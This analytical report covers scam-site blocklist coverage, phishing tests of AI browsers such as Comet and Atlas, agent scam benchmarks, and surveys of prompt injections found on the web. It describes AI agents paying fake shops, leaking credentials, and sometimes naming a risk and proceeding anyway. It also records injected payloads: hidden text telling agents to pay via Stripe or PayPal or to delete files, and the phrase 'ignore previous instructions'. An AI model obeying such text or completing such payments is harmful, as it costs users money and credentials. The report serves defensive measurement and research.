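Google's low response may have other explanations. About 31% of the fake shops were unavailable by the end of the week, and Google may see little point in listing a site that is already offline. It may also give little weight to thousands of reports from one sender.

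### What the delays and the weekly figures leave out

The median delays in the table can't include sites Google had already blocked at the first check. In the bank category, those sites made up more than half of the sites Google blocked by the end of the week. If they had been counted as having zero delay, the median for that category would have been zero.

Of the 793 online purchase scams, Google blocked about 99 at the first check, added about 113 during the week and left about 581 unblocked. The 95.8-hour median covers only the 113 or so added during the week. No median exists for all 793, because nearly three quarters were still unblocked when the monitoring ended. For all 374 bank impersonation sites, the median would be shorter than 29.5 hours, because Google was blocking about 57% of them by that point.

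Kaur and colleagues also measure time from when ReDence finds a site, which may be long after the site went live. Certificate logs contain renewals as well as first certificates, so a domain in the feed could be months old. The paper doesn't report the sites' ages. The first check probably covers some sites that had been live for minutes and others that had been live for weeks, so coverage in the first hour after a site went live may have been below 16%.

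Even the first check may not have been immediate. It found 17.7% of the sites unavailable, although ReDence normally needed a working site to investigate. The paper attributes this to takedowns by domain registrars, but so many takedowns within a few minutes are unlikely. Either more time passed than the description suggests, or some sites blocked the monitoring browsers and were counted as unavailable because the team treated any error code that way.

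The team's reports make the seven-day figures harder to interpret. The four services confirmed 412 cases in which a report had helped them identify a site. Google confirmed 83 of these, out of roughly 675 sites that it added during the week. Without the reports, Google's coverage after seven days might have been anywhere from 16% to 31%, depending on how many of its other additions also resulted from them.

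Hosting providers gave clearer evidence that the reports had an effect. Of the 71 providers, 26 confirmed that the reports helped take down 583 sites, and 27 never replied. Those 583 sites are equal to about 60% of the number that became unavailable during the week, so the rise from 17.7% to 41.3% is a poor guide to how quickly providers remove scams that are reported less thoroughly.

The monitoring may also have raised coverage. Both browsers send information about visited pages to their makers, so each test visit gave the companies another chance to notice the site. *PhishFarm* used blank pages to avoid this problem, but researchers can do that only on test sites they control.

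The sample also contains only scams that ReDence could recognise. In the earlier test, it missed job scams that asked for money only after moving the victim to WhatsApp or Telegram, investment sites that hid their deposit demands behind registration, and fake government sites that showed harmless pages to visitors from places they weren't targeting. Other scanners probably struggle with these too, which would make their coverage of all scams lower than the study's figures. But the sample also leaves out any scam that Google caught and ReDence missed, which would make the study's figures too low.

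### Why phishing tests give much higher scores

AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Comparative Test* (2025) seems to contradict these results. The laboratory tested browsers and security products on 250 phishing addresses between 1 and 11 November 2025. Norton's antivirus product blocked 95%, and none of the products blocked any of 250 harmless addresses. The table compares this test with the first-check figures from the October 2026 study.

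| Protection | All scams, 2026 | Password theft only, 2026 | AV-Comparatives, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 16.3% | 44.1% | 41% |
| Edge | 15.2% | 41.6% | 65% |
| Malwarebytes | 16.0% | 36.8% | 71% |
| Norton | 20.1% | 49.9% | 95% |

Part of the gap comes from what each test counts. AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Test Methodology* excludes fake online stores, fraudulent investment schemes, tech-support scams and advance-fee fraud. In the 2026 test, all four systems did worse than their overall average on fake shops, investment scams and advance-fee loan scams, but better on tech-support scams. The gap shrinks by about half for Edge, and by about two fifths for Malwarebytes and Norton, when only password-theft sites are counted.

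For Chrome it removes the whole gap, but Chrome's score in November 2025 was unusually low. It had fallen from 70% to 41% over the laboratory's four rounds that year. By January 2026 it was back at 72%, according to a blog post, tech-news2025's *Microsoft Edge* (2026). If we use the January score instead, password theft accounts for about half of Chrome's gap too.

Some of the remaining difference may come from the products. AV-Comparatives tested the paid Malwarebytes and Norton programs with their browser extensions, while Kaur and colleagues tested standalone extensions. The definitions of phishing also don't match exactly, because AV-Comparatives includes pages that impersonate a company to collect card details, even if they don't ask for a password.

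The age and source of the addresses probably explain much of the rest. AV-Comparatives takes its addresses from spam emails and a web crawler and tests them as soon as it receives them. By then, some recipients of the spam may have reported the addresses, and Google has long collected addresses from Gmail spam. A domain from the certificate logs may not have had any visitors yet.

In the boot shop example, the page went live at 9:00 and the blocklist added it at 11:20. A researcher watching the certificate logs might test the page at 9:10 and record a miss. A laboratory that received the address in a spam email at noon would test it immediately and record a success. Both could fairly call the page new, and their results would differ only because they tested it at different times.

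An older test shows the effect of starting late. *Q2 2021 Web Browsers vs. Phishing* (Skybakmoen and Phatak, 2021) tested browsers on 996 phishing addresses every six hours. Chrome blocked 92.4% of them at the first test and 92.9% after seven days, most likely because its list already included most of the pages before the test began. In the 2026 study, where the sites came from certificates, Google's coverage doubled over the same period.

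Security products still score well at blocking phishing addresses. In the laboratory's August 2026 round, NordVPN's tool blocked 94% of 250 addresses and came third behind Avast and Norton, according to TechRadar's *NordVPN's antivirus tool blocks 94% of phishing sites in latest independent test* (2026). These scores measure detection of phishing pages already in circulation, so they don't show how well the products block fake shops.

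### Google's objection to the Which? test

Browser tests also give conflicting results about which browser is safest. The British consumer organisation Which? tested browsers against 800 phishing sites in an undated study from 2024 or earlier. On Windows, Firefox blocked 85% of them, Edge 82%, Opera 56% and Chrome 28%. On Macs, Firefox blocked 78%, Safari 77% and Chrome 25%.

Which? describes the sites as newly discovered and says it tested them very shortly after discovery. ITPro's *Google Chrome branded the least effective browser for stopping phishing attacks* calls them "newly created", which is a stronger claim because a site can be online for days before it is discovered.

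Google disputed the results, pointing out that Firefox relies mainly on Google's Safe Browsing service to block phishing, so Firefox and Chrome should offer nearly the same protection. Some tests support this argument. Skybakmoen and Phatak found overall block rates of 84.6% for Chrome and 83.2% for Firefox. In an older NSS Labs test, reported by SecurityWeek, their initial block rates were 82.7% and 84.0%.

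But other tests found a gap like the one in the Which? results. In January 2022, AV-Comparatives measured 77% for Firefox and 34% for Chrome, according to a press release from Gen Digital (2022), which owns the Avast and Norton brands. The laboratory's 2025 results are even harder to explain, because Firefox and Chrome both scored 70% in the first round, but by November Firefox had 74% and Chrome 41%. With 250 addresses, chance could move a score by about six percentage points either way, which is much less than Chrome's fall. A decline in Google's list should have lowered Firefox's score too.

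Firefox may have had protection from another source, or the test setup may have kept Chrome's checks from working fully. The published results don't show which. Google's objection is a good reason for caution in ranking browsers by these scores, but it doesn't show that Chrome's low scores were wrong.

Which? pointed out that its test gave a widely shared phishing site the same weight as one that only the testers had visited. The October 2026 study did the same. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, a few large attacks drew most of the victims, so protection systems that tend to catch busy sites first may protect a much larger share of visitors than the share of sites they catch. That would be little help to someone whose agent finds an obscure scam shop through a search.

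## AI browsers tested on live phishing pages

An AI browser can protect its user from a malicious page in two ways. It can check the address against a blocklist and refuse to open the page, or, if the page opens, the agent can read it, notice that something is wrong and stop. The security companies LayerX and Guardio ran the best-known tests in 2025. LayerX tested the blocking, and Guardio looked mainly at what the agent did once a page had opened.

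### LayerX's block rates

LayerX took the 100 most recent phishing pages from feeds such as OpenPhish and PhishTank and tried to open them in two ordinary browsers (Edge and Chrome) and three AI browsers (Genspark, Dia, and Perplexity's Comet). When OpenAI released its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025, LayerX tested it on 103 malicious pages.

| Browser | Pages tested | Blocked | 95% confidence interval |
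|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 100 | 54% | 44–64% |
| Chrome | 100 | 47% | 37–57% |
| Dia | 100 | 46% | 36–56% |
| Comet | 100 | 7% | 3–14% |
| Genspark | 100 | 7% | 3–14% |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 103 | 5.8% | 2–12% |

LayerX recorded only whether each browser let the page open. It gave the agents no task, so the results can't show whether Comet's or Atlas's agent would have recognised the pages as phishing.

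The last column gives roughly the range of true block rates that would fit a sample of this size. Atlas blocked six pages and Comet seven, a difference too small to suggest that Atlas was worse. Chrome's gap with each of them is far too large to be chance. Edge's lead over Chrome is less certain. Edge did better on about 14 pages and Chrome on about 6, and two equally good browsers would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine.

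These intervals assume that every page is independent. Phishing pages from one campaign often share a domain, and a blocklist may add them all at once, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. LayerX also tested Atlas later than the other browsers. It calls this the same test but doesn't say whether it used the same pages, and most phishing pages from the first test would have gone offline by then.

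LayerX summed up its results by saying that users of Comet and Genspark were up to 85% more exposed to phishing than users of the other browsers, and that Atlas users were up to 90% more vulnerable. The percentages describe something else:

| Comparison | Fall in pages blocked | Rise in pages let through |
|---|---|---|
| Comet and Chrome | 85% | 75% |
| Comet and Edge | 87% | 102% |
| Atlas and Chrome | 88% | 78% |
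| Atlas and Edge | 89% | 100% |

Comet blocked 7 pages where Chrome blocked 47, which is 85% fewer. But a user's exposure depends on the pages that get through, and those rose from 53 to 93, or about 75% more. LayerX's headline figures match the middle column, while its wording describes the last one. The mistake doesn't always exaggerate the danger, because Comet and Atlas each let through about twice as many pages as Edge. (The Atlas rows use the 53% that LayerX gave for Edge in its second report. The first report gave 54%.)

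### A check that was probably missing

LayerX concluded that neither Comet nor Genspark used Google's list, which likely explains their low scores. Chrome shows a red warning page when an address is on the list and a white one when a site's security certificate has a problem. According to LayerX, Comet and Genspark showed only the white one. Dia, by contrast, agreed with Chrome on 97% of the pages.

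All three AI browsers use Chromium, the open-source code underneath Chrome, but Safe Browsing is a separate service that a browser's maker has to connect. Comet's settings page showed that standard Safe Browsing protection was on, and Guardio also described it as active. But Comet showed no red warnings on the 100 pages, while Chrome blocked 47 of them, mostly with red warnings. The settings page was probably wrong, much as phones' settings had been during the *PhishFarm* tests.

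*Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of gap in a study of eight popular products. Six showed no Safe Browsing warning when directed to a known phishing test page, according to Help Net Security's *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices*. A single listed page is enough to reveal a missing warning, but not to calculate a block rate.

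LayerX sells a browser add-on that competes with these protections, and reports that the add-on detected phishing with 98% accuracy. LayerX mentions no test on harmless pages, and without one, a tool that blocked every page would have scored 100%. LayerX's interest in the outcome is also a good reason to distrust the comparison. That interest matters less for the finding about Comet and Genspark, because Ukani and colleagues found that warnings are often missing in such products.

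A missing blocklist check does the most harm on pages that are already on the blocklist, as many in public feeds are. Chrome's advantage over a browser without the check is smaller on new scam sites. In the October 2026 field study, Chrome blocked 12.5% of new fake shops at the first check. A browser with no protection would have let through 100% of them instead of 87.5%, an increase of about 14%. LayerX demonstrated a phishing page so new that every browser it tested let it through.

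### Guardio's fake shop and bank email

Guardio's *Scamlexity*, published in August 2025, reports tests of Comet's agent on pages that had already got past the blocklist. Guardio, which sells protection against scams, used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet, and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. The agent found the watch, put it in the basket, filled in the saved address and card details, and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation.

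Comet's agent sometimes refused to buy because it suspected a scam, and sometimes asked the user to finish the checkout. The test shows that the agent could buy from an obviously fake shop, but Guardio doesn't say how many runs it made or how many ended in a purchase, so we can't tell how often it would.

In the second test, the researchers sent an email from a new ProtonMail address, posing as an investment manager at the bank Wells Fargo. The email linked to a real phishing page that had been active for several days. Comet's agent marked the email as a task from the bank, opened the link, asked the user to enter their login details and helped fill in the form.

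In these tests, the blocklist did not include the phishing page, and the agent also missed clues that a careful person might have noticed.

The blocklist was almost certain to miss the shop page because Guardio had only just made it, so Chrome would probably have opened it too. The bank page had been online long enough for Google to find it. Guardio says Safe Browsing still hadn't flagged it, but doesn't explain how it checked. If Guardio inferred this from the lack of a warning in Comet, the page could already have been on Google's list.

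The agent missed clues that it could have caught without any list. The shop's address did not belong to Walmart, and a bank's investment manager would not normally write from a ProtonMail account. In the bank test, the user never looked at the suspicious email but could still have noticed the page's wrong address before typing a password, whereas the user in the shop test had no such chance. Connecting Comet to Google's list would fix most of what LayerX measured, but it would not help when an agent ignores these clues on an unlisted page.

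Limits on what an agent can do reduce the harm even when its judgement fails. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser could not use saved passwords or autofill data, according to the browser's release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas* (2026). It therefore couldn't have given a fake shop the card details stored in the browser, as Comet's agent did, although a user could still have typed them in.

### How often agents fall for scams

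Larger experiments from late 2026 measured how often agents fall for scams, which Guardio's tests did not. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built working copies of 363 reported scam sites on their own computers. They gave agents ordinary tasks on these sites, such as booking a rental, and recorded whether the agent took the final harmful step, usually a payment. Every site showed a sign of fraud before that step. The agents used six recent models, each from a different company, with the same simple browser controls.

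The agents took the harmful step on 11% of the phishing sites when using GPT-5.6 Luna and 35% when using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with the other models in between. They completed 94% to 100% of the tasks on 53 legitimate sites, so they were not avoiding the harmful step on the other phishing sites just by refusing to act in general.

The scams that worked best were much like the fake boot shop. Agents went ahead in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The rate was 31% for shops and other sellers that never deliver. Google's blocklist showed a similar weakness in October 2026, when it caught far fewer fake shops than password-stealing pages. Agents and the blocklist may therefore miss many of the same sites.

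Poor recognition explains only part of this. When Wu and colleagues asked directly whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had previously deceived them. In 45% of the cases where an agent was deceived, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent questioned a deposit to a private individual, then paid it, although the site stated that the money wouldn't count towards the rental. Agents that went ahead despite a concern usually said they did so because the user had requested it.

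A one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams reduced deception by 24 percentage points in the three models tested with it, and reduced task completion on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

These rates may be too low for fake shops outside the experiment, which may show no sign of fraud before payment. The researchers deliberately made the fraud visible on the test sites, and on about half of them they had to add the revealing claim or condition themselves. The experiment had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

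*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled counterpart to Guardio's bank test. It tested seven models with invented account details on simulated login pages, some legitimate and some not. In phishing runs where the user supplied a link and asked the agent to sign in, the models sent account information to an unauthorised page between 19.9% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 76.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) of the time.

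When the agents only had to sort an inbox, every model leaked less but left more legitimate requests unfinished. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 1.8% of the phishing runs but submitted nothing in 88.3% of the legitimate ones. Its low leak rate therefore doesn't show that it recognized phishing pages, since it rarely logged in anywhere.

*CredLeakBench* defines phishing broadly. One case in eight used the service's correct domain over an unencrypted connection, which is unsafe but which most people wouldn't call phishing. Opus 4.8 submitted details in 90.6% of these cases when asked to sign in. Without them, its leak rate for that task would fall from 31.2% to about 23%.

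Even so, the rates are far above the 2% that Wu and colleagues found for passwords and similar information. The models and tasks differed, and so did the clues to fraud. In *ScamWorld*, a sign of fraud appeared on the page itself, while in *CredLeakBench* the agent usually had to notice something wrong with the address or the connection. Wu and colleagues also found that hiding a site's address from the agents increased deception by only 2 points, which could be chance, so agents seem to judge a site mainly by what its page contains.

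Ahmed and colleagues found that it helps to give the agent the genuine domain and tell it to compare that with the page's domain. This reduced GPT-5-mini's leaks from 71.9% to 22.4%, and the model completed more legitimate logins. The same comparison could have exposed both of Guardio's fakes, but not the boot shop, which has no genuine counterpart.

Judging a page by its contents, unlike using a blocklist, doesn't require anyone to have discovered the page beforehand. But the attacker writes those contents and can change them to fool the agent. In Guardio's March 2026 follow-up, *AgenticBlabbering*, Comet's agent warned about a crude fake login page but later gave credentials to a reworked version. Reading the page also exposes the agent to any instructions hidden in it.

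### Judging an address without opening the page

An agent could avoid that exposure if its model recognised malicious addresses before opening them. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MalURLBench*, tested 12 models on this, using 61,845 disguised addresses:

1. The researchers took real malicious sites from public lists, covering seven types of threat, including phishing, fraud and malware.
2. They kept each site's domain but changed other parts of the address so that it looked harmless or familiar.
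3. They put each address into a short message recommending it for an everyday purpose, such as tracking a package or ordering food.
4. They instructed the model to assess the risk, and counted the attack as successful if its written answer accepted the address.

The models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of the addresses. The lower end of this range needs some care because, when a model accepted few of the addresses in one of the ten scenarios, the researchers used another model to rewrite those addresses until they were accepted more often. The table shows the effect of this rewriting on some of the models, averaged over the ten scenarios.

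| Model | Accepted at first | Accepted after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 33% |
| Llama 3 70B | 23% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 85% | No rewriting |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | No rewriting |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 100% | No rewriting |

The original addresses deceived GPT-3.5 Turbo only 14% of the time, so the 33% rate applies to an attacker who keeps adjusting addresses to suit that model. The results for the weakest models are more alarming because the addresses needed no such adjustment to deceive them. Mixtral accepted almost every address, which suggests that it wasn't distinguishing between them at all.

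Kong and colleagues don't report how often the 12 models rejected harmless addresses. A model that called every address dangerous would have scored perfectly but been useless for browsing. They also trained the small Llama 2 model on 280 labelled addresses to make a filter called URLGuard. It reduced acceptance of dangerous addresses from about 98% to 17% across nine scenarios, but the paper doesn't give its false positive rate either.

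The models were also old by the time the paper appeared in January 2026, and neither Wu and colleagues nor Ahmed and colleagues tested any of them later that year. The main test measured the models' written answers, not whether they visited the addresses. In a small additional check, an agent opened three of the disguised addresses after the researchers had confirmed that they contained only advertisements.

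Better models may recognise more disguises, but that wouldn't help with the boot shop's address, which isn't disguised. A reputation service could at least look up the domain's registration date.

### Vendors' replies and the missing retests

Neither LayerX nor Guardio reports a reply from Perplexity about the phishing results. Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue* pointed out that Perplexity had advertised Comet's security features as "already built into the core" of the browser. According to Consumer Reports' *Should You Use an AI Browser Like ChatGPT Atlas?*, when a journalist asked about a different problem, hidden instructions in web pages, the company replied that users could stay safe by "avoiding sites that they don't trust". This advice is hard for users to follow when the agent chooses the sites.

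OpenAI listed no change to Atlas's phishing protection in its release notes from October 2025 to March 2026, though it could have made one without listing it. It then decided to discontinue the browser and move its agent features into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, published by OpenAI, gave August 9, 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working, less than ten months after its launch. The 5.8% result is therefore for a discontinued product, and there is no reason to assume it applies to ChatGPT's current browser features.

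No one appears to have published a repeat of LayerX's block-rate tests. A later LayerX comparison of nine AI browsers and assistants repeats the old scores and marks four of the products as not tested. AV-Comparatives' November 2025 phishing test covered six browsers, but the only AI browser it shared with LayerX's tests was Edge, which LayerX used as an ordinary browser. In February 2026, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of what developers disclose about their agents, found no third-party testing or agent-specific safety evaluations for Comet. Guardio's follow-up in March 2026 again tested the agent's judgement, not the blocklist. Comet's 7% block rate therefore applies to a 2025 version, and Perplexity may have connected a working blocklist since.

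## Web pages that carry instructions for AI agents

The fake shops and login pages in the tests above were designed to deceive anyone who opened them. Other pages carry text written for AI models, which makes indirect prompt injection possible. Three surveys published in 2026 searched the public web for such text and found mostly jokes, protests against AI companies and self-promotion, along with a small number of attempts at fraud.

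### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give the most detailed counts. They collected their examples as follows:

1. They took about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. (A host is a site's full name, so two subdomains of one domain are two hosts.)
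2. They searched the pages for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", and found 27,860 matches.
3. They sorted the matches into groups and reviewed them, largely by hand, to separate real instructions from articles and tutorials that only discuss them. This left 12,075 injections.
4. They ran similar searches on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, and confirmed another 3,312.

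The researchers found 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts in total. Only the Common Crawl data can be used to estimate how common injections are, because Censys and Shodan returned only pages that matched the search phrases. In Common Crawl, 9,676 pages and 285 hosts contained injections, or about 8 in every million pages and 11 in every million hosts.

The number of independent authors is probably much smaller than 2,042. One message, an instruction for a model to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 of the hosts, almost always once per host. A single company or piece of software may have put it on all of them. Across the collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections.

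| Purpose of the text | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 27% |
| Expose visitors that are AI bots | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override the model's instructions, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, site or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | 0.1% |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some injections have several purposes.)

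Khodayari and colleagues class the first row as offensive, but most of it is less dangerous than that label suggests. The most common message in the collection tells the model to return random numbers. Another tells it to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Some of these messages also include objections to AI training, so they probably came from site owners who didn't want AI companies copying their pages.

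About 87% of the injections were hidden from people. Most of these, making up 70% of all the injections, were in parts of a page, or in data sent with it, that browsers never display. The rest were in the displayed part of the page but styled so that visitors wouldn't notice them. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum for accessibility, so some of it may have been faint but readable. This could change the 87% figure only slightly, because contrast doesn't matter for text that browsers never display.

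Users can't see hidden instructions, so they are unlikely to report them to blocklist operators. A hidden instruction also doesn't prove an attack, because many come from site owners defending their own content.

### How often models obeyed

The researchers also tested whether models would follow the injected instructions. They chose 100 different injections, gave the pages containing them to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6%).

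The rate at which models obeyed injected instructions was highest, at 8%, when small models received the page as plain text. Plain text omits the code that shows which parts of the page were hidden, so an injected instruction looks like any other sentence. The two closed-source models, including GPT-5.4, obeyed in 0.6% of their runs across all formats.

In 654 runs that appeared to show resistance, the model produced an error, mainly because the page was too long for it. Excluding those runs raises the overall rate at which models obeyed the instructions only to 1.8%, but it matters more for particular formats. When models received the full server response, they obeyed in 0.2% of runs and produced an error in 26%.

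In six runs, a model pointed out the injected instructions but followed them anyway. In tests by Wu and colleagues, shopping agents similarly mentioned a risk and then paid.

These rates describe text already on the web, much of it written as a joke or protest and not tuned to work on a particular model. A determined attacker could test different wordings first. The models also had no tools, so the worst outcome was a bad summary. The 1.6% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that an agent with a payment card would obey a malicious page.

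### A rise of 32%, from an unknown starting point

Google searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, each containing two to three billion pages. It looked for well-known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether the text was out of place, and then had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, requests that AI agents stay away, and helpful guidance, such as a request to add context to AI summaries. One site contained text meant to lure AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading.

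Google classed two groups as malicious: text meant to steal data and text meant to destroy it, for example by telling an agent to delete all the files on its user's computer. Even these seemed mostly to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw little sign of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google takes this as evidence of growing interest in such attacks, but doesn't report how many cases there were. A 32% rise from 25 cases to 33 could easily be chance, or the result of Common Crawl visiting a different set of pages, but the same percentage rise from 2,500 to 3,300 would be hard to dismiss.

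### The cases of attempted fraud

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used data from the company's own monitoring instead of a public archive. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes twelve cases in detail. Four tried to make an agent spend money:

- A page selling running shoes contained hidden text urging the agent to buy a pair immediately through the payment company Stripe.
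- A site offering 3D models directed agents to a Stripe page to make a donation.
- Two related sites told agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account.
- A software service's page tried to sign the user up for a paid plan.

Another case was a scam advertisement for "military glasses". Its page contained 24 separate attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve the ad. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attempt succeeding against a deployed ad checker.

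Nonsense output was the most common aim in Unit 42's data too, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2% and getting past AI content moderation at 9.5%. Unit 42 rates severity by the action requested, regardless of how likely a model is to comply, so an instruction telling an AI to delete its database counts as critical even if it would never work.

Text in plain view made up 37.8% of the delivery methods that Unit 42 recorded, while Khodayari and colleagues confirmed that only 236 of the 15,387 injections they found (1.5%) were visible. The two groups searched different pages and may have defined visibility differently. For example, Unit 42 counted text in a page's footer as visible, although few people read that far.

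The security company Forcepoint found a similar mixture. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages, including one that routed a donation through Stripe and one of the sites with the $5,000 PayPal request. Some of his labels seem too alarming. He classes one page as an attempt to steal an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service. But the same text included an instruction not to "spit out the flag", which suggests a hacking contest where players search for a hidden "flag". Another page contained instructions for AI systems to credit its author and add the word "cows".

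Sewani takes the reuse of wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling, but this is weak evidence because people also copy jokes from each other. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* points out that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Freestone (2026) wrote in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* that attackers were now using the technique against production AI systems. This goes further than the evidence, since the two companies had found instructions on web pages but no system that had obeyed them.

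*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which the security company Zscaler had published by early July 2026, gives better evidence of an organised operation. One site posed as the documentation for a software library. Hidden text told coding agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence through Stripe or in cryptocurrency. The site would produce a fake licence key after a cryptocurrency payment. The operators had designed the site to rank highly in searches for the library, so an agent could find it without its user's help.

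Zscaler found ten code repositories under one GitHub account, each linked to a site of this kind. According to SC Media, the other sites requested small payments for things such as settling copyright disputes and downloading market analyses.

Zscaler then gave an agent a payment tool with no spending limit and tried 26 models on the fake documentation. Four paid: two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini. Zscaler attributes the payments to the hidden instructions, but the site also showed the payment options to human visitors, and Zscaler does not report testing a version without the hidden text. The agents in *ScamWorld* sometimes paid scam sites too, so some of the four models might have paid without it.

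Zscaler describes the results as "measurable real-world impact", although the payments took place in a sandbox with no real money. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but in larger amounts than the site requested. Zscaler suggests that this money may have come from earlier attacks, but its report contains no evidence that a real user's agent had paid.

Zscaler's second case was a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text claiming that it was the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they could also see the genuine site. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake page. Ahmed and colleagues similarly found that agents leaked fewer passwords when they had the genuine domain for comparison.

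### Old sites with new readers

The sites in Zscaler's report seem to belong to the scammers, so a blocklist can include them like any other scam site. One GitHub account led to all ten payment sites, which makes them well suited to campaign tracking like that of PhishLumos.

Most of the pages in the larger survey were different. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive to see whether the injections had already been there:

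| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Copies already containing an injection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 65.8% |

The last column excludes pages with no archived copy. Even if none of the missing pages had contained an injection a year earlier, the 12-month figure would still be 59%. Most of these pages were therefore at least a year old, and a check that flags new domains would have let nearly all of them through.

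However, the table doesn't show that a new injection will probably last a year, because a snapshot is much more likely to include long-lived pages than short-lived ones. Suppose ten pages carry injections for years, and every day somebody puts up one more page with an injection that lasts a single day. A snapshot would find eleven pages, and ten of them (91%) would have carried an injection a year earlier. But 365 of the 375 pages that existed during the year would have lasted only a day.

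The same study has some evidence of shorter lifetimes. In January 2026, when the researchers revisited the injections in the main content of pages, about 34% were gone. Some had been in job advertisements that had since closed or forms that had changed.

Some popular sites also contained injections. The rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular sites than among those ranked below 100,000, but job boards, web hosts and shopping sites had raised rates even near the top of the ranking. An agent looking for walking boots would spend much of its time on shopping sites.

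### When the text and the site have different authors

Site operators wrote most of the injections, but on many hosts someone other than the operator wrote them. The table covers the Common Crawl part of the survey, with the shares of hosts calculated from the paper's counts.

| Who added the text | Share of injections | Share of hosts |
|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 80.6% | 63% |
| Someone publishing on a platform, such as an employer posting a job | 17.6% | 9% |
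| A user, for example in a comment | 1.8% | 28% |

User comments are a tiny share of the injections because each one typically affects a single page, while an operator can add the same text to thousands of pages at once. But the last two rows make up 37% of the affected hosts, and on those hosts the operator hadn't written the text and may not have known it was there.

URL reputation checks can miss malicious instructions posted on legitimate sites. Suppose the owner of the fake boot shop posts a review on a well-known outdoor retailer's site. The review tells AI agents that the retailer has run out of boots and that they should order from the fake shop instead. The retailer's domain is 20 years old and has earned its good reputation, so an address check would correctly report that the retailer is legitimate, and the agent would go on to read the review.

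A blocklist operator who learned of the review would have no good way to block it. Listing the domain would block an honest shop. Listing only the product page would still block customers who wanted those boots, and the attacker could post the review on another page. The retailer would have to delete the review instead.

Phishing pages on free hosting services pose a similar problem, but a blocklist can list the malicious subdomain without affecting the other subdomains. Here the hostile text and the useful content share one address, so a blocklist that lists it blocks both.

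Criminals already use reputable hosts this way against people. Zscaler (2026) described shared conversations from Anthropic's chatbot Claude that served as ClickFix lures for an infostealer. The pages belonged to a trusted company, but users had put the dangerous content on them.

Several of the fraud cases relied on a reputable site. An agent that obeyed the running-shoe page would next open a payment page on Stripe's own domain, and one that obeyed the $5,000 request would open a page on PayPal's. Because both are well-known payment companies, checking every address the agent visited wouldn't have revealed the fraud unless the first site was already on a list of known malicious sites. Sewani suggests that the attacker chose PayPal because models may judge whether an address is trustworthy. The simpler explanation is that anyone who wants to receive money needs a payment service. Stripe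 or PayPal could close the recipient's account, but only after discovering the fraud.

Blocking every site that carries an injection would cause many false positives. Unit 42 and Forcepoint published lists of addresses that include both scam sites and what look like ordinary blogs and community sites. Unit 42's list includes an article about accessibility settings because its hidden text contains the request for five million cabbages. A company that used the list as a blocklist would stop people from reading that harmless article.

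Even text openly addressed to AI agents can protect them. Unit 42's report begins with a notice telling AI agents to treat the examples in it as educational and not to follow them. A filter that rejected every page with instructions for agents would also reject that report.

### No published time to detection

None of the reports shows how long a page with malicious instructions was online before anyone detected it. Khodayari and colleagues measured how long injections had been present, not when a security service noticed them. Google reports a trend, and Unit 42 describes the intentions behind the injected text. Zscaler lists the scammers' sites but doesn't say when they registered the domains, when the pages went live or when its own products first flagged them. Forcepoint says its products block such addresses, but not when they started blocking them.

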